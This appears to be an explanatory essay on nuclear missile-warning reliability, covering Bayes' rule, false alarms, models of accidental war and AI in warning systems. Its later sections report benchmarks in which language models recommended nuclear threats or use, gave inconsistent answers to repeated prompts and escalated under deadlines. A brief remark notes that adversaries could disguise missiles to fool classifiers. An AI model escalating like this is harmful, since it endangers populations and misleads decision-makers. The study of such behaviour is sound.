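The officers who dismissed the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 could check sensors that showed no launch. An alarm is harder to judge when nobody can disprove it before a leader must decide how to respond. How far the leader should believe it depends on how well the system detects real attacks, how often it raises false alarms and how often attacks happen. The last of these, the base rate, is easy to overlook because warning screens don't show it.

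### Base rates and Bayes' rule

Medical tests show why the base rate matters. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000. A test detects 99 per cent of cases, but it also gives a positive result for one healthy person in 100. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who have the disease test positive, but so do about 10,000 healthy people. Only about one in a hundred of those who test positive is ill, because the disease is so rare that false positives far outnumber true ones.

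Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, is the general method for this calculation. It starts with how likely something was before the new evidence and adjusts that figure according to how well the evidence fits. For missile warning, it can be written in yearly rates:

chance that an alarm is real = d·a / (d·a + f)

Here *a* is the number of attacks per year, *d* is the chance that the system detects an attack, and *f* is the number of false alarms per year. The numerator is the number of alarms per year that real attacks cause, and the denominator is the total number of alarms per year.

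The figures below are illustrative and based on a system that detects 99 per cent of attacks. The assumed rate of attack is once in a thousand years in calm times (*a* = 0.001) and a hundred times that in a crisis (*a* = 0.1).

| | Calm times | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Two false alarms a year (*f* = 2) | 0.05% | 4.7% |
| One false alarm in 50 years (*f* = 0.02) | 4.7% | 83% |

In a thousand calm years, the worse system would give about 2,000 false alarms and one real one, so an officer who dismissed every alarm would almost always be right. The better system gives fewer false alarms, but each is more believable, especially in a crisis, when a leader would have good reason to think it was real.

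Cutting false alarms therefore does not always make a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who would launch if an attack seemed more likely than not would ignore every alarm from the worse system, even in a crisis, and so get no useful warning from it. In a crisis, the same leader would act on any alarm from the better system, and the chance of a false one during a month-long crisis would be about one in 600. Making false alarms rarer still would lower that chance.

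The formula also treats all alarms alike, although some look much more like an attack than others. Strictly, *d* is the chance that an attack would produce the particular alarm on the screen. Few attackers would open with one missile, so *d* for a one-missile alarm is far below 0.99. The passage of time also provides evidence. Marsh, a U.S. Navy lieutenant, noted in the 1985 thesis *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* that if the system predicts an impact in ten minutes and nothing has landed after fifteen, there was probably no launch.

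### What a second sensor adds

Two-sensor confirmation is meant to make false alarms extremely rare. Suppose a satellite system and a radar system each raise two false alarms a year, and each alarm lasts ten minutes. A radar alarm overlaps a satellite alarm if it starts within the ten minutes before or after the satellite alarm starts, a window of 20 minutes. The chance of a false radar alarm in a particular 20-minute window is about one in 13,000. With two false satellite alarms a year, both systems would raise a false alarm at the same time about once in 6,600 years.

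Marsh made a similar calculation for NORAD. She counted six threat assessment conferences over six years and assumed a combined rate of one false alarm a year for satellites and radars. For a false attack by land-based missiles, she assumed that two alarms had to occur within 27 minutes of each other, which gave one double alarm in 19,467 years. She concluded that the United States would "probably never" launch by accident if it required two kinds of sensor to agree. If one kind were enough, she expected the president to have to decide whether to launch nearly once a year.

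Both calculations assume that the sensors' false alarms are independent. If 1 per cent of the satellites' two false alarms a year have a cause that also triggers the radar, joint false alarms occur at a rate of 0.02 a year, or about once in 50 years. That is 130 times as often as if the alarms were independent. The table compares the possible rules, assuming that each sensor misses one attack in 100 and that the misses are independent.

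| Rule for raising the alarm | Attacks missed | False alarms | Chance an alarm is real, calm times | Chance an alarm is real, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 1 in 10,000 | 4 a year | 0.02% | 2.4% |
| Both must agree, no shared causes | 2 in 100 | 1 in 6,600 years | 87% | 99.8% |
| Both must agree, 1% shared causes | 2 in 100 | 1 in 50 years | 4.6% | 83% |

In calm times, an alarm would probably be real if there were no common causes, but even their small share makes it almost certainly false. Common causes matter less in a crisis, when leaders would have reason to believe the alarm with or without them.

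Shared causes of false alarms are easy to find. A research rocket has a hot plume and returns a radar echo, so infrared and radar sensors can both detect it correctly while the crews misjudge its purpose. A fault in a computer that receives data from both can make them appear to agree, as the test data did on NORAD's screens in November 1979. False alarms also cluster in time. The faulty chip of 1980 produced three within ten days, which would be very unlikely if alarms occurred at random about once or twice a year.

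There is still some evidence that the second sensor helps. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, in three of four serious false alarms, officers decided not to respond when the space-based sensors showed no sign of an attack. But four cases are too few to show whether shared causes account for 1 per cent of false alarms or 0.1 per cent.

### Setting the threshold

Raising the threshold for counting a sensor reading as a missile prevents many false alarms but increases the risk of missing an attack. A better sensor or a few more minutes of tracking can reduce both errors, so Marsh's claim that nobody can make one less likely without making the other more likely holds only for a given set of readings.

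The decision to launch has a similar threshold. Let *p* be the leader's belief that the attack is real, *F* the harm of launching at a false alarm, and *M* the harm of holding back during a real attack. Launching does less expected harm only if *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If the two harms are equal, the leader should be more than 50 per cent sure before launching, and if a mistaken launch is ten times as harmful, more than about 91 per cent sure.

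Fear of a first strike lowers this threshold by raising M. M is large if the first warheads would cut off the command network, and small if the submarines and their communications would survive. American war plans added another reason for haste. According to the National Security Archive, planners listed Soviet and Chinese missile bases, air bases and nuclear command centres as "time urgent" targets that they wanted to strike as soon as warning arrived.

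The same fear raises the estimated attack rate, so in a crisis a leader believes an alarm more readily and also needs less confidence in it to act. NORAD's procedures had a similar effect. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair's account that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence (advance signs that an enemy was preparing to attack). Any two of these justified a report of high confidence, so when intelligence supplied one in a crisis, a single sensor was enough to supply the other. Officers also worried about sabotage, so in a crisis they would treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack.

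Under such a rule, a crisis removes the protection of the second sensor just when leaders are most inclined to believe an alarm. The system moves to the first row of the table above, where a report of "high confidence" would be right 2.4 per cent of the time. It would be right half the time only if attacks were as frequent as false alarms, with a chance of about 1 per cent every day. That could be a reasonable estimate at the worst moment of a severe crisis, but not for months of general tension.

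Russian procedures may change in a similar way. Barrett and colleagues, quoting a study edited by Podvig, write that the satellite signal may matter less once forces are on high alert. Radar data alone can also produce a "missile attack" signal, although the criteria may then be stricter and the tracking time longer.

A higher threshold could also raise the base rate, if supporters of launch on warning are right that the policy deters attacks. A Hudson Institute study describes this as a tension within command systems between the risk of deliberate nuclear use and the risk of an accident. The simple formula omits this effect because it treats *a* as fixed.

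### Three models of accidental war

Several researchers have used calculations of this kind to estimate the risk of an accidental nuclear war. Some of them use "launch on warning" more narrowly than usual, to mean launching on evidence from one kind of sensor, and "launch under attack" to mean launching only after two kinds indicate an attack.

Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, compared four American policies: launch on impact, launch on attack assessment, launch under attack and launch on warning. They worked out how to calculate, for each policy, the chance of an accidental strike and the chance of being unable to respond to a real attack. Their model followed the warning from sensors through communication links and computers to the steps that authorise a launch. A response could fail because the warning system malfunctioned or because the attack had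 destroyed part of the forces. They called their treatment of force survival "very crude", which is a serious weakness for choosing a policy, because the case for launching early depends on how much would be lost by waiting. The model is useful mainly because it shows what each policy gains and loses, whereas a calculation of accidents alone would always favour waiting.

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, looked only at crises. Wallace told Peace Magazine that the system had too many locks for an unauthorised release of weapons to become a coordinated attack. He and his colleagues were concerned instead that warning crews might run out of time. They modelled the sequence from alarm to launch and found that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they adopted launch on warning, which both superpowers seemed to expect to do in a serious crisis. Using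 NORAD's data on false alarms, they concluded that about half of all lengthy crises would include an alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

This estimate depends heavily on how long crews take to resolve an alarm. Barrett and colleagues later assumed that resolution times follow an exponential distribution, which means that an unresolved alarm has the same chance of being resolved in the next minute however long the crew has been working on it. The chance that an alarm is still unresolved when the decision time runs out is then e^(−w/y), where *w* is the decision time and *y* is the average time to resolve an alarm.

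Using middle values from this earlier work, Barrett and colleagues estimated that crews need an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve an alarm. American leaders have about 20 minutes to decide if the alarm shows land-based missiles and about three if it shows submarine missiles. These decision times assume a launch based on one kind of sensor, and the 20-minute figure is well above Blair's estimates. About 0.3 per cent of alarms would remain unresolved after 20 minutes and 40 per cent after three. At 149 possible threats a year, the middle figure for 1977 to 1983, a 30-day crisis would bring about 12 alarms. The chance that at least one would outlast the decision time is 4 per cent if all appear to be land-based missiles and 99 per cent if all appear to come from submarines. A result of 50 per cent therefore depends on the assumed mix of missiles and on a distribution of resolution times that,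 as Barrett and colleagues acknowledged, rests more on mathematical reasoning than on data.

Marsh had already criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey, which counted every conference about a possible threat as a false alarm and assumed that retaliation would be automatic if an alarm took too long to resolve. NORAD used "false alarm" only for the far rarer alarms that reached the next level of conference. Marsh also attributed the growing number of conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new rules about when to hold a conference. Her objections suggest that the 50 per cent figure is better read as the chance that leaders would face an unresolved alarm than as the chance that they would launch.

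Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly risk that the United States or Russia would launch nuclear weapons in response to a false alarm. They used a fault tree, a diagram that shows the combinations of events that could cause a disaster. In the main branch, a false alarm leads to a launch only if it reaches a threat assessment conference, officers pass it on to the leader, and the leader orders a launch. In a crisis, an unresolved lower-level alarm can also reach the leader. The model treated false alarms as random events with a constant average rate. Because most inputs were uncertain, they ran the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a value for each uncertain input from a range.

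In the model, the yearly chance of a crisis ranged from zero to 6 per cent, with 2 per cent most likely, or one crisis like the Cuban missile crisis every 50 years. Each crisis lasted 13 to 30 days. The false alarm rates came from NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983, and the model assumed that the Soviet and Russian systems worked much like the American one.

| Yearly chance of a launch at a false alarm | If leaders might launch even in calm times | If leaders would launch only in a crisis |
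|---|---|---|
| Average | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

Decision time had a large effect on the risk. The median risk fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts and each believed that the other had done so. Terrorist nuclear explosions that a government might mistake for an attack added little to the risk.

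The least certain input was whether a leader would launch in response to such an alarm. No leader ever has, so Barrett and colleagues used a statistical rule for events that have not yet happened. It starts by treating every probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, then adjusts for the cases on record. They had no cases for crises, so the average probability of a launch was one half. For calm times they had one case, the Norwegian rocket, which did not lead to a launch, and this lowered the average to one in three. Few people who know the procedures would expect a president to launch at one in three such alarms in peacetime. It is also doubtful that Yeltsin seriously considered launching.

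Simple arithmetic with these inputs comes close to the model's average results. The average chance of a crisis is about 2.7 per cent a year, and half of that is 1.3 per cent, close to the 1 per cent that the model gives for crises. For calm times, the model uses the same statistical rule to estimate how often officers would pass an alarm on to the leader. If officers passed on none of N alarms, the estimated chance that they pass on the next is roughly one in N. If those N alarms came over 37 years, the yearly rate is N/37. Multiplying the two gives about one in 37, whether there were 20 alarms or 200. One-third of that is 0.9 per cent, about the size of the calm-time risk. The estimate is therefore a poor measure of sensor quality. Barrett and colleagues found that fewer false alarms did not reduce the risk in proportion, and they advised readers to give less weight to particular values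 than to ranges and trends.

They also checked their results against history. Thirty-seven years without an accidental launch would be surprising if the yearly risk were above 8 per cent, so the record rules out only estimates higher than that. It is compatible with a yearly risk of 2 per cent or one thousands of times smaller.

### Later estimates

Later estimates cover other causes of nuclear war besides false alarms. In *What Are the Odds*, Lundgren (2018) used Bayes' rule to estimate the probability of nuclear wars that begin with an international crisis, an accident or misperception, or a conventional war. He put the expected probability of nuclear war at over 50 per cent for a 66-year period in which none occurred. Spread evenly, this is a little over 1 per cent a year.

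Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, also put the risk of a full-scale nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year. At 10 per cent a year, the chance of surviving 60 years without a nuclear war would be less than one in 500, so that figure is almost certainly too high. At 0.1 per cent, current policies could continue for about a thousand years before a full-scale war, which he thought too optimistic. This leaves 1 per cent, or a range from about 0.3 to 3 per cent.

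The estimates of roughly 1 per cent are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman's earlier work, and all the estimates depend on the same few decades of history. Hellman derived his upper limit from the historical record but set his lower limit by judgment. Most of the about 1,000 people he had informally polled agreed that 0.1 per cent seemed too low, but they had no more experience of nuclear war than he did.

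### Judging an alarm without a known attack rate

Critics can reasonably object that a leader with a few minutes to decide will not apply a formula, and that nobody knows the attack rate to put into it. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats probability as a degree of belief and acknowledges that the figures may be "fuzzy" when little evidence supports them. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, also sees significant challenges in applying methods from nuclear power and spaceflight to deterrence.

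The Cuban missile crisis shows how far informed people can disagree about risk. Hellman collected estimates from several participants. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put it at one in 100. President Kennedy, according to his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, put the odds of war between one in three and even. Suppose a system with two false alarms a year had raised an alarm during those 13 days. If these were their estimates of the chance of a Soviet surprise attack, Dillon should have dismissed the alarm, Bundy should have thought it 12 per cent likely to be real, and Kennedy at least 82 per cent. They were judging the wider risk of war, so the figures for an attack should be lower, but the gap between them would remain.

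Bayes' rule is still useful without an exact attack rate. An alarm is more likely real than false only if *d·a* is greater than *f*. With two false alarms a year, a leader who believes an alarm is probably real must therefore believe that attacks are currently occurring at least twice a year. In calm times an adviser can confidently reject that belief, whether the true rate is one attack in a hundred years or one in a million. In a crisis the rule may not settle the matter, because reasonable estimates of the attack rate can lie above or below the false-alarm rate.

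People already reason this way without the formula. During the moon alarm of 1960, Slemon checked the base rate by asking where Khrushchev was. Leaders and their staff can do much of this reasoning before a crisis by agreeing on how much evidence they would need and which sensors could fail together. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst's related choice between warning a leader now and waiting for more information, and it allows for signals that are not independent.

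Such preparation requires a good estimate of the false-alarm rate, which officials can measure but outsiders cannot check. Barrett and colleagues reported in 2013 that NORAD had chosen not to release its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, so their model relied on figures that were about 30 years old.

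## What AI would do in missile warning

Unlike NORAD, the U.S. Space Force, which operates the warning satellites, has published a recent figure for false readings, though from an earlier step in the chain. Its crews were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false ones for every real one (Sodders, 2023, *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*). These numbers imply only five or six real events a month, which seems low for a time of war in Ukraine and the Middle East, so the two figures may not count the same things. The false events are not false alarms of an attack but false tracks, which software creates by provisionally joining spots of heat into a moving object and which a crew member usually dismisses.

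Machine learning could remove many of these tracks before a person has to look at them. Governments and companies have tried or proposed using computers to predict an attack before any launch. Researchers have also tested how language models would advise a leader in a nuclear crisis.

### Separating missiles from clutter

A missile-warning classifier starts with infrared images taken seconds apart. Software joins bright points in successive images into tracks and describes each track with numbers, such as its speed, altitude, brightness and changes of direction. A missile plume accelerates upwards for several minutes and then goes dark. A forest fire may be as bright but stays in one place, and sunlight reflected from clouds may seem to move but does not follow the missile's pattern. No single measurement separates every missile from every harmless source, so the classifier learns which combinations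 of measurements are typical of missiles and which are typical of harmless sources.

Supervised learning means learning from labelled data (Center for Space Policy and Strategy, Aerospace Corporation, 2025). The Space Force has plenty of such data for ordinary launches, because its archives hold years of tracks that were later found to be real or false.

The arms company Northrop Grumman used these archives to develop a program called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. The idea won a Space Force competition in 2022, and the project had a budget of $5.4 million. According to Sodders, the program analyses dozens of features of each track as it comes in. In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it cut the false ones by 80 per cent without discarding any real event. At that rate, crews would still see about 240 false tracks for every real one.

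The trial is weaker evidence about missed missiles, because the Space Force did not announce how many of the 100,000 tracks were real. If the proportion was the usual one in 1,200, only about 83 were real, and a program that missed 3.5 per cent of real missiles would have a one-in-twenty chance of catching them all. If half the tracks were real, the same result would be far stronger evidence.

How much a miss would matter depends on what happens to the tracks that the program rejects. Sodders said the aim was to reduce the number of false events that operators see. But Defense News' *Northrop harnesses machine learning to aid Space Force missile parsing* (2024) quoted John Stengel, a Northrop director, as saying that the program would still show the operator a track that "doesn't seem like a real missile". Showing every track saves operators less work, but it is safer because they can correct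 a wrong label. If the program hides a track, only another sensor can reveal the mistake.

The Space Force expected to accept the program by March 2025, and Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* gave 2025 as the date of its first operational use. There is no clear public evidence that this happened. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems*, an undated web page, still describes the program as a "concept" and puts the reduction in false tracks at 70 per cent.

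The Space Force has also begun using a new version of FORGE, the ground system that processes data from the warning satellites. The 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted it on 23 September 2025. Its developer, SciTec (2025), claimed that it had "AI/ML throughout the stack", meaning AI and machine learning at every level of the software, and that this made the system much more sensitive. The Space Force's Space Operations Command described the software as faster, more accurate and more automated, but did not mention AI in its announcement. The clearest public claim that American missile warning already uses machine learning therefore comes from a company advertising its product. The claim is plausible, but it does not specify which steps use machine learning or how well they work.

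Stengel said that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. More sensitive processing could do the same. The extra false tracks may therefore offset part of the benefit of better filtering.

People may still outperform some of the automation. *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, a profile from DVIDS, the military's media service, reports that one operator was faster and more accurate than the system every time at an important automated task. The profile is publicity and does not identify the task, so it is weak evidence about the technology in general.

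### Inputs unlike the training data

A classifier is most reliable when new cases resemble those it learned from. Missile tests and short-range missiles fired in regional wars provide many real examples, but none of a large nuclear attack. Such an attack might produce hundreds of plumes close together, some partly hidden by others, while explosions or jamming impaired the sensors. A program trained on simulations of such an attack would learn the developers' assumptions, and testing it on simulations built on the same assumptions would not show whether those assumptions were wrong.

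New weapons cause a smaller version of the same problem. Stengel said that Northrop has to update the training scenarios when countries modify their weapons or introduce new ones. Until then, the program can only classify a new missile by its resemblance to old ones. A simple classifier with two labels will assign one of them even to an object that resembles nothing in its training data. An adversary could also study which features such programs use and try to make a missile look harmless or a harmless object look like a missile.

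Developers can add a separate check for unfamiliar data using unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled data. It can learn what normal sensor readings look like and flag unusual ones. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests using AI in this way to recognise faulty sensors. That could have helped in 1979 and 1980, when the command posts' displays contradicted data directly from the sensors. But a real surprise attack would also produce unusual readings, so an unusual reading can only be a reason to look more closely.

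Even if a program classified every launch perfectly, leaders would still have to judge what the launch was for. The alarms over the Norwegian research rocket in 1995 and the Soviet missiles in March 1980 both involved real launches. Labelling them correctly would have removed neither alarm, because the doubt was about their purpose. Agahi likewise distinguishes detecting a launch from judging whether it is a threat, which requires political and military context that an AI system may lack.

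### Alerts within five seconds

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the armed forces, asked companies for software that would do more than sort tracks. The Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine would merge video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of threats in space and from missiles. Military Times quoted the request as seeking "actionable, confidence-scored alerts". The software would have to display results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two.

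Under the request, an analyst could make each decision, a person could supervise a process that runs without waiting for approval, or the alerts could drive an "automated" process. The Pentagon also wants direct connections to other machines in the command system. The request covers both space and missile threats, but Military Times discusses it mainly in relation to missile defence, where commanders must decide quickly which incoming weapons to shoot at. It does not show that the Pentagon plans to connect such alerts to nuclear command and control. Companies had until 24 September to respond, so the request is evidence of what the Pentagon wants rather than what it has.

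According to ExecutiveGov (2026), the software must normally handle 20 to 30 megabytes of data a minute, with bursts of about five gigabytes, roughly 200 times as much. It must also keep working with degraded data and tell apart objects that are close together, which existing tools struggle to do. A large missile attack could create all these conditions at once, and it is also the event with the least real data for testing the software.

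The five-second limit covers only the time from when data arrives to when it is displayed. The crew would still have to decide whether to believe the alert.

### What a confidence score means

A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches how often the program is right. About nine in ten alerts scored at 90 per cent should be real. A program can rank alerts correctly and still be badly calibrated, for example if only 80 per cent of the alerts it scores at 99 per cent are real.

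A classifier can be miscalibrated because the mix of cases in training differs from the mix in use. Suppose developers train it on equal numbers of real and false tracks so that it sees enough real ones. A score of 99 per cent then means that the track's features are 99 times as common among missiles as among false tracks. In daily operation, with 1,200 false tracks for every real one, the odds are 99 to 1,200, and the chance that the track is real is only about 8 per cent. Engineers can correct for this if they know the true proportion of real tracks, but that proportion would change during a war, and the correction would have to change with it.

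The Space Force can check an AI system's scores for ordinary launches against what crews later establish, but nobody can check a score for "nuclear attack on North America" because there have been no such attacks. That score would partly reflect the developers' assumptions about how often attacks happen and what they look like, yet it could look as exact on the screen as one tested on thousands of launches. The label "high confidence" had the same weakness in October 1979, when a radar attached it to a falling rocket body.

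### Merging satellites and radars in one program

Two-sensor confirmation assesses satellite and radar data separately before comparing the results. A machine-learning program can instead combine both streams of data into a single score. This can improve detection, because a plume and a radar echo that are each too faint to count alone may be convincing together, especially if they fit the same flight path.

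The danger of a merged score is that strong evidence from one kind of sensor can outweigh the absence of evidence from the other. Suppose the program treats a pattern in the satellite data as 10,000 times more likely during an attack than without one, and the lack of radar detections as ten times more likely without an attack. The combined evidence still favours an attack by a thousand to one, so the merged score would be very high even though the two-sensor rule would not be met. If both estimates are right, the merged score is the better guide. But an unforeseen fault in the satellite data would make the figure of 10,000 wrong, and the two-sensor rule is meant to protect against such faults.

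Designers could weaken the separation in less obvious ways. The program might use a satellite track to tell the radar software where to search, then accept a fainter echo there than it would elsewhere. This would detect more real missiles, but the radar report would depend partly on the satellite report. Two separate classifiers could also make the same errors if developers had trained both on the same simulated attacks. Even rare shared causes can make joint false alarms far more frequent.

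A warning centre can get much of the benefit of merging sensor data and keep the protection of separate sensors by displaying each sensor's result next to the merged score, and by treating a disagreement between them as a sign of a possible fault in the system. SAC's officers had to make a similar comparison by hand after June 1980. Nobody outside the government can tell whether newer American software keeps the results separate. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop classed the merging of warning data by older, rule-based programs as a low-stakes use of AI. That judgment seems reasonable as long as officers can still see the separate sensor data.

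### RYAN and the search for signs of war

In the 1980s Soviet intelligence ran a programme called RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", to detect an attack before any missile left its silo. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, it began in May 1981, when the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, told a conference that the United States was preparing for nuclear war and ordered officers abroad to look for signs of a surprise attack.

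Gordievsky and the historian Christopher Andrew published some of Moscow's instructions in 1991. In February 1983 the KGB told its London officers to watch for lights burning late in government buildings and unusual movements by senior officials. It also told them to monitor blood donation and the price paid to donors, although British donors were unpaid. By November 1984 the list had grown to 292 indicators, according to a KGB catalogue that survived in East German files.

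The KGB also used a computer model to judge whether the United States might be tempted to strike first. According to a 1990 report, declassified in 2015, by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers to the White House, the model combined about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data. It scored Soviet power against an American score of 100. Soviet officials considered 60 adequate for their country's safety and 40 dangerously low. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

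Such a score is hard to connect to the chance of an attack. It could fall because the Soviet economy was doing badly, even if American intentions had not changed. The KGB had no earlier American nuclear attacks from which to learn how much weight each item deserved. The computer could add up 40,000 judgments consistently even if the judgments were wrong.

Gordievsky recalled that officers in London did not believe an attack was coming but sent alarming information because Moscow had asked for it. Moscow could then take their reports as support for its fears. Similar reports from several capitals would have looked like independent confirmation, although the same instructions had produced them all.

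Historians disagree about how much RYAN contributed to the tension of November 1983, when NATO practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war. The advisory board disagreed in 1990 and wrote that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". It pointed to the unusual military measures and to RYAN as signs that the fear was real.

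The historian Simon Miles rejected this view in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), arguing that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack during the exercise. East German records show that the KGB was still building up RYAN in 1984, so a finished warning system is unlikely to have driven decisions in November 1983. There is good evidence that the KGB searched seriously for signs of an attack and that its methods favoured alarming reports, but much weaker evidence that RYAN brought Soviet leaders close to ordering a strike.

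### Current tools for predicting an attack

Modern predictive tools take in far more data, including satellite images, ship movements, news and social media, and can find patterns that nobody listed in advance. The best-documented example comes from Rhombus Power, an American company that The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes critically. The company has a $200 million Air Force contract for software to support strategic decisions, and has reportedly tracked North Korean missile launches for a government client it did not name. Its advisers include the retired general Stanley McChrystal, who wrote that it had predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than American intelligence agencies had.

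According to The New Republic, the company's software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 per cent, were accurate. That rate is impossible to judge without knowing what the predictions were about. A program that predicted every day that no nuclear war would start the next day would have a perfect record but no value. Predicting rare events is much harder. Suppose a tool is right 78 per cent of the time, both when a country is preparing an attack and when it is not, and the chance of such preparations is one in 1,000. When the tool reports preparations, the chance that it is right is about one in 280.

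Such tools can also calm a crisis. Rhombus officials said theirs had eased tension between Pakistan and India. According to them, it picked out movements at Pakistani bases that an observer might have misread as a sign that Pakistan was readying nuclear weapons. This claim comes from the company, but the use is sensible because an analyst facing an alarming report most needs evidence against an attack.

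An early prediction gives leaders hours or days instead of minutes to check it, but it may also tempt them to act first. American planners use the phrase "left of launch" for measures that stop a missile before it takes off, from cyberattacks to strikes on launchers. A false prediction could therefore lead to an attack even though no warning satellite had detected anything. The New Republic quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, as calling the widespread use of AI to monitor other states' nuclear forces "especially destabilizing". Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop also considered predicting an adversary's behaviour one of the riskier uses of AI.

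Public records show that the American military buys predictive software and that one supplier has used it to follow missile activity. There is no public evidence that such predictions enter NORAD's assessment or a president's nuclear briefing.

### Language models as nuclear advisers

A language model in this chain would probably receive intelligence summaries and a question, and return a written assessment or a recommended action. Several research groups have tested what models recommend in fictional crises. The largest of these tests is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI.

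Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios for the benchmark, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. In those 76, the model had to recommend one of five actions: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers varied which nuclear-armed state was making the decision and sometimes added sentences to raise the pressure. They gave each of the resulting 9,514 prompts to eight models five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

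The models recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of escalation answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were more common. Threats and use together made up 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE and 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Across all models, the rate was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues did not call this gap bias, because some differences may reflect the states' real policies.

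Extra pressure had a smaller effect. The researchers added sentences stating that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the rate of nuclear answers by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four for GPT and GLM. The rate did not change significantly for the other five models.

For a leader who needs one answer, the most worrying result is how often the answers changed when the researchers repeated the same question.

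| Model | Prompts with five identical answers | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

Some of this variation comes from a setting that makes a model choose its words partly at random. Reducing the randomness would make the answers more consistent, but not necessarily better. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

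In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had three AI models lead opposing nuclear-armed states through 21 simulated crises. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of the games. According to Jensen and colleagues, he found that threats more often led the other side to escalate than to give in. Models under pressure sometimes reduced their violence but never made concessions or withdrew. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when there was a deadline, which is worrying for an adviser in a process that lasts minutes.

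Nuclear use occurred in under 2 per cent of answers in Jensen and colleagues' study and in 95 per cent of games in Payne's. Part of the difference is that each game contains many decisions. A model that chose nuclear use in 2 per cent of decisions would do so at least once in nearly half of all 30-decision games. The rest probably arises because Payne's models faced an opponent that reacted, in a crisis that could build up over many turns, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked about one decision at a time. A short test can therefore make a model look safer than it would be in a long crisis.

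Simulations like these can reveal faults that should rule a model out, such as recommending a nuclear threat in one run and restraint in the next, but they cannot show how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. A military system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and people would decide what to do with its advice. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, so their results do not show whether experts would have been more consistent or cautious. They cite a simulated conflict between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

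The benchmark's fixed options left out some of what a good adviser would suggest, such as asking for more information, consulting allies or sending a private message to the other side. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers, often to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. Both studies tested what models would do in a crisis. A larger gap for missile warning is that neither measured how well a model can judge whether an alarm is true, which is the first thing a leader with an ambiguous warning needs to know.

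### The view that militaries are keeping AI out

In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, the strategist Peter W. Singer (2026) argues that such tests study something that will not happen. He says no leader would hand the most important decision of a lifetime to a machine or follow its advice against their own judgment, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. He also cites the lack of training data and the risk that opponents would manipulate an AI's inputs. American law calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch.

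Singer also argues that militaries have little need for AI in nuclear war. In conventional war, they use it to find thousands of moving targets and strike them quickly, but most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence about China's priorities, although requests for its most secret nuclear work might not be published.

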